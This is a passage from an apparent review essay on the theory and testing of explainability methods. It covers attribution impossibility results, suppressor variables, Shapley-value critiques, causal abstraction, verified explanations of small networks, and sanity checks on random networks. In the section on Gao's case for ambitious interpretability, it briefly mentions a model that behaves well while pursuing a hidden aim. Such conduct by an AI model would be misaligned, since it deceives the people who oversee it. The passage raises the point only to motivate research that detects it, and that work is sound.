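Bilodeau and colleagues also show that a user who has stated the question precisely can often answer it without any attribution. To tell f from g, she can evaluate the model at x = 1.1, where f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.9.

They prove a version of this for spurious features, such as a watermark that a model should ignore. The question is whether the output changes by at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. The user tries n random values within that range and reports a dependence if the output changes. If the output can never change faster than L times the change in the feature, she raises no false alarms and detects a real dependence with probability

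1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give a detection rate of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially when several features may act together. For ten pixels, a rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations by the paper's calculation. The user also has to know L, which is rarely available for a real network. The impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients even with the limit on L.

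This result is good evidence for foundations, if that means definitions and tests. The successful procedure is almost trivial, and the main work was writing down what the user wanted to know. The result gives less support to the search for better axioms, and a pragmatist could accept all of it.

Unlike attribution, repeated evaluation has the weakness that the user must suspect a feature before she can test it. A heatmap can suggest which feature to test, as it did for the company whose model relied on drivers' mouths instead of their cheeks. A method used this way doesn't need a guarantee, as long as it produces good suggestions often enough to be worth the time, which experiments can measure.

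### Credit for a feature unrelated to the target

Bilodeau's theorem concerns questions about the model, while Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) raise a problem with what people conclude about the world. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, they argue that common methods give high scores to features that carry no information about what the model predicts.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) contains an example that can be put in medical terms. Suppose a clinic wants to estimate the severity of a disease, z. It records a patient's blood pressure, x₁ = z + d, where d is the effect of age, and also records x₂ = d. Age and severity are independent. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers z exactly.

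For a patient with z = 2 and d = 3, the inputs are x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3. If all the averages are zero, Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP both multiply each input by its weight in the model. The scores are +5 for blood pressure and −3 for age, which add up to the correct output of 2. Age gets a large score even though it carries no information about the disease by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction by removing noise from another feature.

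A doctor who sees the −3 might conclude that the disease is milder in older patients, or that the model treats them differently. Both conclusions would be false, because the output doesn't vary with age. The usual tests of faithfulness would not expose the mistake, because they check whether removing a feature makes the model worse, and removing x₂ does. Using a readable model, as Rudin recommends, doesn't help either, because x₁ − x₂ is about as readable as a model can be.

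Haufe and colleagues therefore propose the statistical association property, under which a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all violate it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), an earlier paper from the same line of work, had offered association only as a tentative definition of importance.

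Whether the score of −3 is correct depends on the question it is meant to answer. It describes the formula correctly, since changing only x₂ in the patient's record from 3 to 4 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But when the patient actually grows older, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the output stays the same, so the score is wrong as an answer about the disease.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) had already drawn this distinction for two versions of SHAP in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. One version fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, while the other accounts for correlations between them. One version worked better in their credit risk example and the other in their biology example, so they concluded that the choice depends on the application. But accounting for correlations doesn't fully solve the clinic's problem. If z and d are normally distributed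 with equal variance, the second version gives blood pressure 2.25 and age −0.25, so age still gets some credit.

Haufe and colleagues accept that people ask different questions. For example, a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know that the model uses x₂, so the association property would be the wrong criterion for her. They conclude that researchers should find out what users need and turn it into a formal requirement before designing an algorithm. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend something similar.

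Haufe and colleagues' own work gives an example of theory leading to methods. The Pattern technique relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. In the clinic's case the output is z, which has no correlation with age, so age gets no credit. PatternLocal extends the idea to non-linear models, and they report gains on benchmarks where researchers know in advance which features carry information. But those benchmarks use artificial data, and suppressors may matter less in other settings.

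### Exact Shapley scores and irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that even exact SHAP scores are misleading, not just the software approximations that some critics blame. Their first example is a small logical function that can be read as a lending rule. The bank approves a loan to an applicant with a job only if her credit record is clean, and to an applicant without a job only if she has savings.

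Consider an applicant with a job, a poor credit record and some savings. The bank refuses her, and her savings play no part in the decision, because the rule never looks at the savings of people with jobs. If all eight combinations of the three features are equally likely, the bank approves half of them, and the exact Shapley scores are:

- credit record: −3/8
- job: −1/4
- savings: +1/8

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. The only such set here consists of the job and the poor credit record, so savings are irrelevant but still get a positive score. They also found relevant features that score zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for every number of features from four up, there is a function and an input for which an irrelevant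 feature has the score with the largest absolute value.

A defender of Shapley values can answer that the +1/8 has a clear meaning. When nothing else is known about an applicant, learning that she has savings raises the chance of approval from 1/2 to 3/4. The Shapley score averages over such states of partial knowledge, whereas an abductive explanation concerns only what determines this particular decision. The abductive explanation is plainly better for an applicant who asks why the bank refused her, but the Shapley score may be reasonable for an analyst who wants to know how informative each feature is.

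Huang and Marques-Silva go too far when they write that Shapley values will "necessarily" mislead, because their argument shows only that misleading cases exist. They say such cases were not at all uncommon among the functions they examined, but they examined functions with yes/no features and assumed every input was equally likely. They propose a measure that always gives irrelevant features a score of zero. Computing it requires listing every abductive explanation, which they concede is difficult for complex models.

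### Limits that do not depend on completeness

Other theorems also cover methods that are not complete. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat many attribution methods as simple approximations of the model around an input. Bilodeau and colleagues summarise that paper's "no free lunch" result as saying that the explanation always fails to match the model in some neighbourhood. For instance, a straight line that fits g perfectly just below x = 1 is badly wrong below x = 0.5. The limitation is mild if the user knows which neighbourhood she cares about, because she can choose a method that approximates the model there.

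*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of strongly correlated features. Suppose a dataset contains both monthly and annual income. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on monthly income, and another an equally accurate model that relies on annual income. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change from one run to the next, while a stable ranking will be wrong about one of the models or put neither feature first. The core of the proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it. The check rules out a logical error, but does not show how often equally accurate models differ enough for the ranking to matter.

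*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) contains the broadest of the recent results. It starts with the set of all functions the model could be, given its output for one input and what the user already knows about it. An explanation rules out some of those functions. The paper calls the explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex, by a standard measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

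By this definition, gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. The explanations become informative if the user knows that the model is simple or stable, for example that the tree is shallow or the slope changes slowly. A provider could also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region, not just at one point. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act without such additions.

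Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactuals for their clear definition, but a clear definition evidently doesn't guarantee that an explanation reveals much about the model as a whole. A rejected applicant may not need to understand the whole model. The income that would have led to approval is useful to her even if countless complicated functions are consistent with it. The theorem is a more serious problem for an auditor who hopes to judge a model's general behaviour from a few individual explanations.

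There are also positive theorems, but they mostly cover models that need little explanation. For example, SHAP recovers the components of a model that is a sum of one-feature functions. A statistics blogger who signs herself Jessica describes an extension that adds scores for combinations of features, in her account of a 2023 talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the Günther paper. The extension can represent a model exactly if it includes the largest combinations that the model uses. But with 20 features, there are more than a million possible combinations, and a list that long would explain very little.

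### A test on trained image networks

Whether attributions reflect what ordinary networks have learned is an empirical question. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the training data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped identify the animal. In the second, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and in the third, on none.

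The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. On a standard measure of classification, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on similar images but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If attributions reveal what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in the attributions for these networks than in those for the others.

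The watermark stood out whether or not it had been informative during training. Clark and colleagues measured how much importance five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, placed on the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in that importance, while its informativeness during training accounted for at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector that has no access to the network, a similarity already found in earlier tests on networks with random weights.

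This evidence comes from one task with modest networks, and the watermark may have deserved some of the importance the maps gave it. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had a watermark, so it did affect their outputs somewhat. But the maps could not distinguish a network that relied on the watermark from one that had learned nothing from it. The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 on rebalanced images did reveal the difference, and measuring it required no explanation method.

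## Formal guarantees and small networks explained in full

Theory can also produce explanations with guarantees. For some networks, researchers have proved which inputs determine a decision. For a few, they have proved that an account of the internal mechanism implies most of the network's accuracy. This work suggests what a field that put foundations first might deliver. The results are exact, but nearly all concern networks far smaller than the ones people worry about.

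### Feature values that guarantee the output

Huang and Marques-Silva prefer abductive explanations to Shapley scores. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's output whatever values the other features take.

In their lending rule, the credit record decides for applicants with a job, and savings decide for everyone else. An applicant with a job, a clean record and savings gets her loan, and two different sets guarantee this:

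- Job and clean record: the bank ignores the savings of people with jobs.
- Clean record and savings: if she has a job, her record gets her the loan, and if she doesn't, her savings do.

No single feature is enough. She learns from the first set that she could spend her savings and still be eligible, and from the second that she could lose her job and still be eligible. Both explanations are correct, so proving that an explanation is correct doesn't show that it is the only correct one.

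Software usually finds such a set by starting with every feature fixed and releasing them one at a time. After each release, it checks whether the output could change, and if so, it fixes that feature again. The order of release can change which set it finds. Releasing savings first leaves job and clean record fixed, while releasing job first leaves clean record and savings fixed. With many features, this procedure can also miss the smallest set, which may take an exponential number of checks to find.

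According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), checking whether even a single set of features guarantees a neural network's output is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can become impractically slow as the network grows. To speed up the check, the paper merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, which outputs a range of values instead of one. If every value in the range leads to the same decision, the guarantee also holds for the original network.

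*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates cautious limits on how far the output can move, so it can discard irrelevant features without choosing an order. It reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than an earlier tool, VERIX+, on networks it describes as medium to large. Because the limits are cautious, an explanation may include features that a complete check would remove, so the paper also estimates how far the explanation is from a truly minimal set.

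Another option is to change the model, for example to a neural additive model, which is a sum of small networks that each take one feature as input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of checks for such models from exponential to logarithmic, and each check involves only a small network. According to the paper, the checks "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models", so a "large" network in this research is still small by industry standards.

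The guarantee is also narrow. A set of 300 pixels may fix the label "horse" without showing what the network recognised. The guarantee has to cover images that no camera would produce, unless researchers limit the values the other pixels can take, and then it holds only within those limits. Abductive explanations are most useful when a model has a dozen meaningful inputs, as a lending model might, but in those cases Rudin would question whether the bank needs a black box.

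### A formal test for claims about mechanisms

Causal abstraction is a formal standard for claims about how a network gets from input to output, which a set of decisive features doesn't show. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a simple algorithm describes a network correctly if changing a value inside the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching value inside the network.

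Their main example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. Two triangles and two squares get a "yes". So do a triangle with a circle and a square with a star, because the objects differ in both pairs. Two triangles and a square with a star get a "no". One algorithm for the task judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements:

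answer = [(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)]

A network could give the right answers in some other way, so its outputs alone don't show that it uses this algorithm. Geiger and his coauthors describe a small handmade network that does use it. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both zero exactly when x₁ = x₂. Two more neurons do the same for x₃ and x₄.

To test the match, we run the network on the inputs (1, 1, 1, 0). The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is "no". We then run it on (0, 1, 0, 0), where the second pair is equal, and copy the values of the second pair's neurons into the first run. All four neurons are now zero and the answer becomes "yes". The algorithm's answer also changes to "yes" if we replace its judgement of the second pair with "equal". Researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network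 and the algorithm agree. Frequent agreement is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it shows that the output depends on the value.

Trained networks rarely keep each value in its own neurons. When researchers trained a network on the pairs task, they found no group of neurons that matched the algorithm. They found a match after rotating the activations, which means describing them along new axes that each mix several neurons. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by adjusting it so that, after swaps, the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

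### Mappings that fit almost anything

A rotation is a simple mapping between the network and the algorithm, but nothing in the general definition of causal abstraction requires the mapping to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. They assume that:

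- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- each layer preserves enough information to identify the input
- some pattern of activations at each layer produces each possible output
- the network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, a powerful enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that make the network produce the required answer. The results of the swaps then match the algorithm's perfectly, even though the algorithm is in the mapping rather than the network.

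The experiments go further than the theorem, since they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like those about Mary and John, in which one person gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm tracks whether the giver is named first or second. With a flexible non-linear mapping, models with random weights matched this algorithm in 100% of the swaps. These models had learned nothing, so the score can't be evidence of a mechanism. When the mapping was limited to rotations, the match in the largest model was close to perfect only after full training, and it rose roughly as the model learned the task.

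In practice, flexible mappings still have limits. On the pairs task, an algorithm that copies the first object before computing the answer stayed at about 50% agreement with every kind of mapping. Sutter and his coauthors think their mapping network was too small to find the match. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

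Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. Geiger and colleagues grant that, on a minimal definition, the network implements all those algorithms, because the mapping lets an experimenter control the output exactly as each algorithm predicts. But they don't think this makes every algorithm a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to also predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried.

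For example, if we explain a child's ability to compare pairs of shapes and faces with the three-step algorithm, we would expect her to compare pairs of arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. A network should generalise in the same way if it stores the judgements in a form that its own later layers use. We have no reason to expect this if the judgements exist only under a contrived mapping. Geiger and his coauthors cite a study in which variables found with linear mappings helped to predict whether a model would handle unusual versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

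They therefore want to restrict the mappings when the aim is prediction, but expect the right restriction to differ between systems. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which include rotations, but some networks store information in other ways. One small network trained to repeat sequences used a vector's direction to represent a symbol and the vector's length to represent the symbol's position in the sequence. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss a mechanism like this, but allowing any mapping can lead them to find mechanisms that aren't there.

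Linear mappings can also give misleading results. In a follow-up, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a false grammar rule under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A normal language model doesn't follow this rule, but its activations contain one direction that separates men from women and another that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear mapping can join the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" pushes the activations towards a plural verb. The swap test then detects a mechanism the model doesn't use.

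Nobody would seriously propose that rule, so their second case is more worrying. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark had suggested that language models might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations had failed to find a carry. With an only slightly more flexible mapping, swaps changed the tens digit much as a carry would. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. If the model relied on those dimensions for carrying, it should have made many more mistakes. This is strong evidence against the carry, though the researchers note that models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

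This history supports the call for precise definitions, because nobody could prove such results about a vague claim to have "explained" a network. It also shows that a definition can depend on facts about networks. Whether a swap test means anything depends on which mappings are reasonable, and that depends on how networks store information. Researchers have to learn this partly by experiment, so they couldn't have completed the definition before studying any networks.

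### What a general definition adds

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of interpretability meant to cover the whole field. A model is interpretable to a user if reasoning from the input, once it is translated into her terms, always gives her the same result as running the model and translating its output. For example, suppose a model receives an image of a digit and outputs 1 for even numbers. If the model is interpretable to a user, then whenever she recognises a 4 and concludes "even", it outputs 1.

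Under this definition, interpretability depends on the user, and it is a matter of degree because the two routes may agree on some inputs but not others. Any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user. Sutter found a similar problem in causal abstraction, and in both cases the solution is to restrict the translation. Here the translation must preserve concepts, so that everything the model treats as red is also red to the user.

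Checking the definition directly is impractical. An image of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. That is far too many to test, although the paper is wrong that it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the output depends on the image only through ten yes/no concepts, only 1,024 cases need checking. The definition is therefore useful as advice for building models that work through a few concepts. It is less useful for an existing language model, because someone would first have to find a short list of concepts that captures everything relevant. The "user" in the definition is also a mathematical function, and only experiments with people could show which function describes a real doctor or loan officer.

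### Two accounts of the same networks

Researchers have disagreed about how small networks work even when they fully understood the task. In one case, a later team used formal proofs to test the competing explanations.

The networks combine the elements of a mathematical group. In the main example, the elements are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the one with the same effect as doing both. There are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, and the network has one hidden layer.

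In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and converts the product back into a rearrangement. They gave four lines of evidence. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and gave a quite different account, in which each neuron checks a simple condition, such as whether the combined rearrangement moves object 2 to position 4. If it does, the neuron stays inactive. Otherwise, the neuron adds support to the answers that don't move the object there.

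Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had observed real properties of individual neurons, and that every network in the study had both properties. But neither account fully described how the neurons work together. The first team hadn't explained how the neurons multiply matrices. The second team's description fitted many possible choices of weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

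Wu and his coauthors also found in the weights that the network learns a small set of points that every rearrangement moves onto one another, much as certain rotations of a tetrahedron move its corners onto other corners. For five objects, a typical set has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. This also explained why networks learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix more often than another, which had puzzled the first team. The more common kind needs 25 neurons, while the other needs 100.

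### Testing an explanation with a short proof

To test their account, Wu and his coauthors turned it into a proof that the network answers a certain share of questions correctly. One can always establish the accuracy of such a small network by trying every question, but that takes no understanding of how it works. If an explanation is good, it should allow a shorter proof. The method, which Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024, has four steps:

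1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation claims.
2. Calculate how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. Calculate the most that the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce this lead.
4. Count the questions for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

Suppose the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and the differences between it and the real network can reduce this lead by at most 2. The real network must then be right as well. If the differences could reduce the lead by 7, the proof can't guarantee the answer to that question, although the real network may still get it right. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the third step accounts for every difference between the explanation and the real network.

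According to Wu and colleagues, the idealised network's scores depend only on how a proposed answer differs from the right one. If the network gets one question right, it gets all 14,400 right, so one calculation replaces thousands.

They trained 100 networks on the five-object task. A proof based on their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The average guarantee over all 100 was 50.4%, and calculating it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every question. A proof based on Stander's account was valid but useless, because it guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network when the real accuracy was about 100%.

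The average of 50.4% combines two very different groups of networks. In 55 of the networks, Wu and his coauthors found no departure from their explanation, and the average guarantee was 91.7%. Since 0.55 × 91.7% is 50.4%, the guarantee for the other 45 must have been zero or very close to it. Inspection showed that in those networks some pairs of points were missing, or the neurons did not all use the same projection of the points. The researchers say they discovered these gaps by trying and failing to prove good bounds. An average test score would not have revealed the gaps, because the networks still answered correctly.

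This is probably the best evidence that a formal standard can help resolve a dispute between explanations. More familiar experiments had not settled this one. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by changing parts of the network and observing the effects. Wu and his coauthors repeated those experiments on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results again favored it, so the original results were only weak support.

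But a score of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because someone has to translate an informal account into a proof and may do it badly. Wu and his coauthors translated the rival account themselves and acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They also regard the account as partly right, which a score of zero doesn't reflect. The researchers resolved the dispute by inspecting the weights closely and finding a third explanation that included both earlier observations. The proofs then showed how many networks it covered.

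The method was also feasible because the task was tiny. Nobody can list every possible input to a language model, and a threefold saving on a two-second calculation has no practical value in itself. A proof of accuracy also requires a definition of the right answer, which exists for rearrangements but not for most requests to a chatbot.

### Gao's case for ambition

Gao wants to extend this kind of understanding to much larger networks. One of his two main reasons is that internal evidence can separate hypotheses that look the same from outside, such as whether a model is honest or merely behaves well while it pursues a hidden aim. He compares this to fixing a program by inspecting it in a debugger as it runs, instead of guessing from a few printed messages. Barez and colleagues, however, say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods can handle the crucial failures that behavioural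 tests miss.

Gao's second reason is that future AI systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones. Engineers who know only that a safety technique works can't tell when it will stop working. Understanding why it works gives them a better chance of predicting whether it will work on the next system, or at least of noticing before it fails. If a pragmatist chooses a task on today's models, success on it may not carry over to later ones.

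Gao argues that good measures of progress exist for such an ambitious programme, although critics often say its progress can't be measured. According to Gao, these measures are so strict that current techniques score far below the maximum. One measure tests written descriptions of features. Researchers use a description to predict the feature's activations, substitute the predictions for the real values, and check whether the model performs as well as before. Another, called causal scrubbing, tests explanations of circuits. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and again check whether the model performs as well.

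Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones and try to move gradually to stricter ones. This helps prevent a field from declaring success too early. But researchers can't use a measure on which everything scores zero to decide which of two techniques is better, just as the 0% guarantees didn't reflect what Stander's account got right. The choice of weaker measures therefore matters a great deal, and Gao admits that researchers will find flaws in those too. He also sees a problem with incentives, because a result that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than earlier ones. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

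### Sparse circuits

Gao's main evidence of progress is work he and his colleagues published in late 2025. They trained new language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. This makes it easier to find a small part of the model responsible for a behaviour.

Gao compares circuits in the sparse models with a well-known 2022 circuit for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it left out the model's other main type of component. Gao reports that the sparse models' circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity have about half a dozen channels and neurons, which makes them more than 200 times smaller on this rough count. He says a person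 can often fully understand one in a day.

The new circuits also passed a somewhat harder test, though it is still weaker than full causal scrubbing. When researchers set everything outside a circuit to its average value over sentences of the same kind, the averages may still contain useful information, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Gao's team used averages over the model's entire training text, which removes more of this information.

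Gao himself points out the main weakness of the comparison, which is that his team trained new models to be readable, while the 2022 researchers explained an existing one. The small circuits therefore show that training can produce more readable models, but not that anyone can now explain ordinary ones. Gao expects that researchers could extend the approach to existing models, perhaps by linking a sparse model to an ordinary one for a narrow range of inputs. Even in the sparse models, neurons and connections chosen at random are much harder to understand than those in the selected circuits.

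He also accepts that sparse training can't itself scale to the most advanced models. A nearer goal is a readable model comparable to GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He hopes the patterns found there would help researchers understand a readable GPT-2, and so on. The result may matter just as much to people who share Rudin's preference for readable models, since sparse training is an early, small-scale attempt to build a language model that is readable by design.

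### Whether full understanding is possible

A commenter on Gao's post questioned the goal of "full understanding." If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it looks unattainable, because a model contains more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. Even a person with plenty of time who studied only the parts relevant to one question would have to account for the whole model, to show that nothing elsewhere in it would change the answer.

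Gao could settle for strong evidence instead of certainty. The commenter was once more hopeful about this, but pointed to findings that make it difficult in practice. In some models, other components take over when researchers disable one, and some attention heads work against the answer that the rest of the model supports. Someone who examines a single circuit could easily miss both effects. The commenter also asked why anyone should still call the programme ambitious if it aims only for good evidence about particular questions, since pragmatists want that too.

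This is a strong objection to the literal goal of full understanding, but a weaker one to the research. Wu's team fully explained only about half of their networks, but learned exactly where their explanation failed. The commenter wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue because they seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems in the future. The commenter also thought the two sides quite possibly disagreed little about what to do next.

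## Tests for false and rival explanations

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a type of analysis common at the time, they found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the study and argues that explainability research has the same problem with false findings.

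The salmon's "active" regions came from testing many places. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tests each one. If an analyst tests 10,000 cubes and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 500 cubes will pass even in a dead fish. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0005% for each cube.

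The fish was a good test of the analysis because everyone knew there was nothing to find. A neural network with random weights can serve the same purpose because it has learned nothing, and Sutter and colleagues used one this way. Statisticians call such a comparison case a null model.

The 2025 paper gives a small example with BERT, a language model often used to classify text. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for patterns in its activations that matched whether a review was positive. Several patterns passed the 5% threshold without a correction for the number of tests. The researchers left out the correction on purpose and expect that it would remove these results. A probe trained on the same activations also beat chance, but probably for a different reason. Even a random network gives "awful" and "wonderful" different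 activations, so the probe can use real information that comes from the words themselves rather than from anything the network did.

### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already tried this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back to the input. After each step they computed new saliency maps for the same pictures. By the end, the network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that reflects what the network had learned should have changed completely.

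The maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions instead of single pixels, changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. The combination of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM failed in the same way.

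Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird's outline remained visible after many layers had become random, but the signs of the scores quickly became unrelated to the original ones. Someone who looked only at the size of the scores would miss this change. The outline remains visible because the method multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background stands out even when the network is random.

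In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. The maps from the failing methods also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. In a single-layer network, the researchers traced this resemblance to the architecture. Neighbouring units switch on in the same pattern across a uniform patch, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even in an untrained network.

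Some of these faults had simple fixes. Within a year, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) showed how to modify two methods so that their maps lost most of the bird's outline when the weights were randomized.

But passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model somehow, which is weak evidence that the map is right. A program that used a network's weights to generate random dots would pass, since new weights would give new dots. Researchers sometimes forget this. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds that its maps change when the weights do, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

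### Whether the saliency test was fair

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that failing the test is also less conclusive than it looks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map for the trained network should highlight it, and a map for a random network may too. The two maps then look alike because of the picture, and their similarity is weak evidence against the method. Photographs with one centred object could cause the same problem.

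They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to focus on something that a random network would not be expected to single out. In one task, they put a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle in the same image, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both networks were 99% accurate. In another task, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the objects from one group. Guided Backpropagation, the method that had failed in 2018, now highlighted the right object in their examples, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

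This disproves the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, but it is weaker evidence that the method is useful. Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods, and they show example maps without measuring how often the method succeeds. The original problem also remains for a developer debugging an ordinary image classifier, because on ordinary photographs the map looked the same whether or not the network worked. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a correct map should have differed between their networks, and the maps still did not distinguish them.

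Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with maps that don't depend on it. But they argue that a carefully designed version of the check may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones. They suggest comparing methods on one task at a time, using artificial images with known right answers. This is close to what the pragmatists do, but it also requires someone to say in advance what a correct explanation would look like.

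### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a check similar to the saliency tests on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. An autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one, then test whether the description helps a model pick out the words that activate the feature. A high average score is supposed to mean that the features are interpretable.

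Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared the trained model with several variants:

- the model as it was before any training
- the model with new random weights of the same average size and spread
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (the vectors that represent each word when it enters the model)
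- a control in which every occurrence of a word received fresh random numbers, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

The study sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained models, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models was narrower in larger models than in the smallest one, which is worrying because people want to explain the larger models. An earlier study of one-layer models had found that the scores did distinguish trained models from random ones.

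This may be because a random model treats the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word. One feature from an untrained model was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. A description such as "the word 'trainers'" therefore predicts its activity very well. Another feature responded to "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". In the control, words had no stable representation, so there were no such directions to find.

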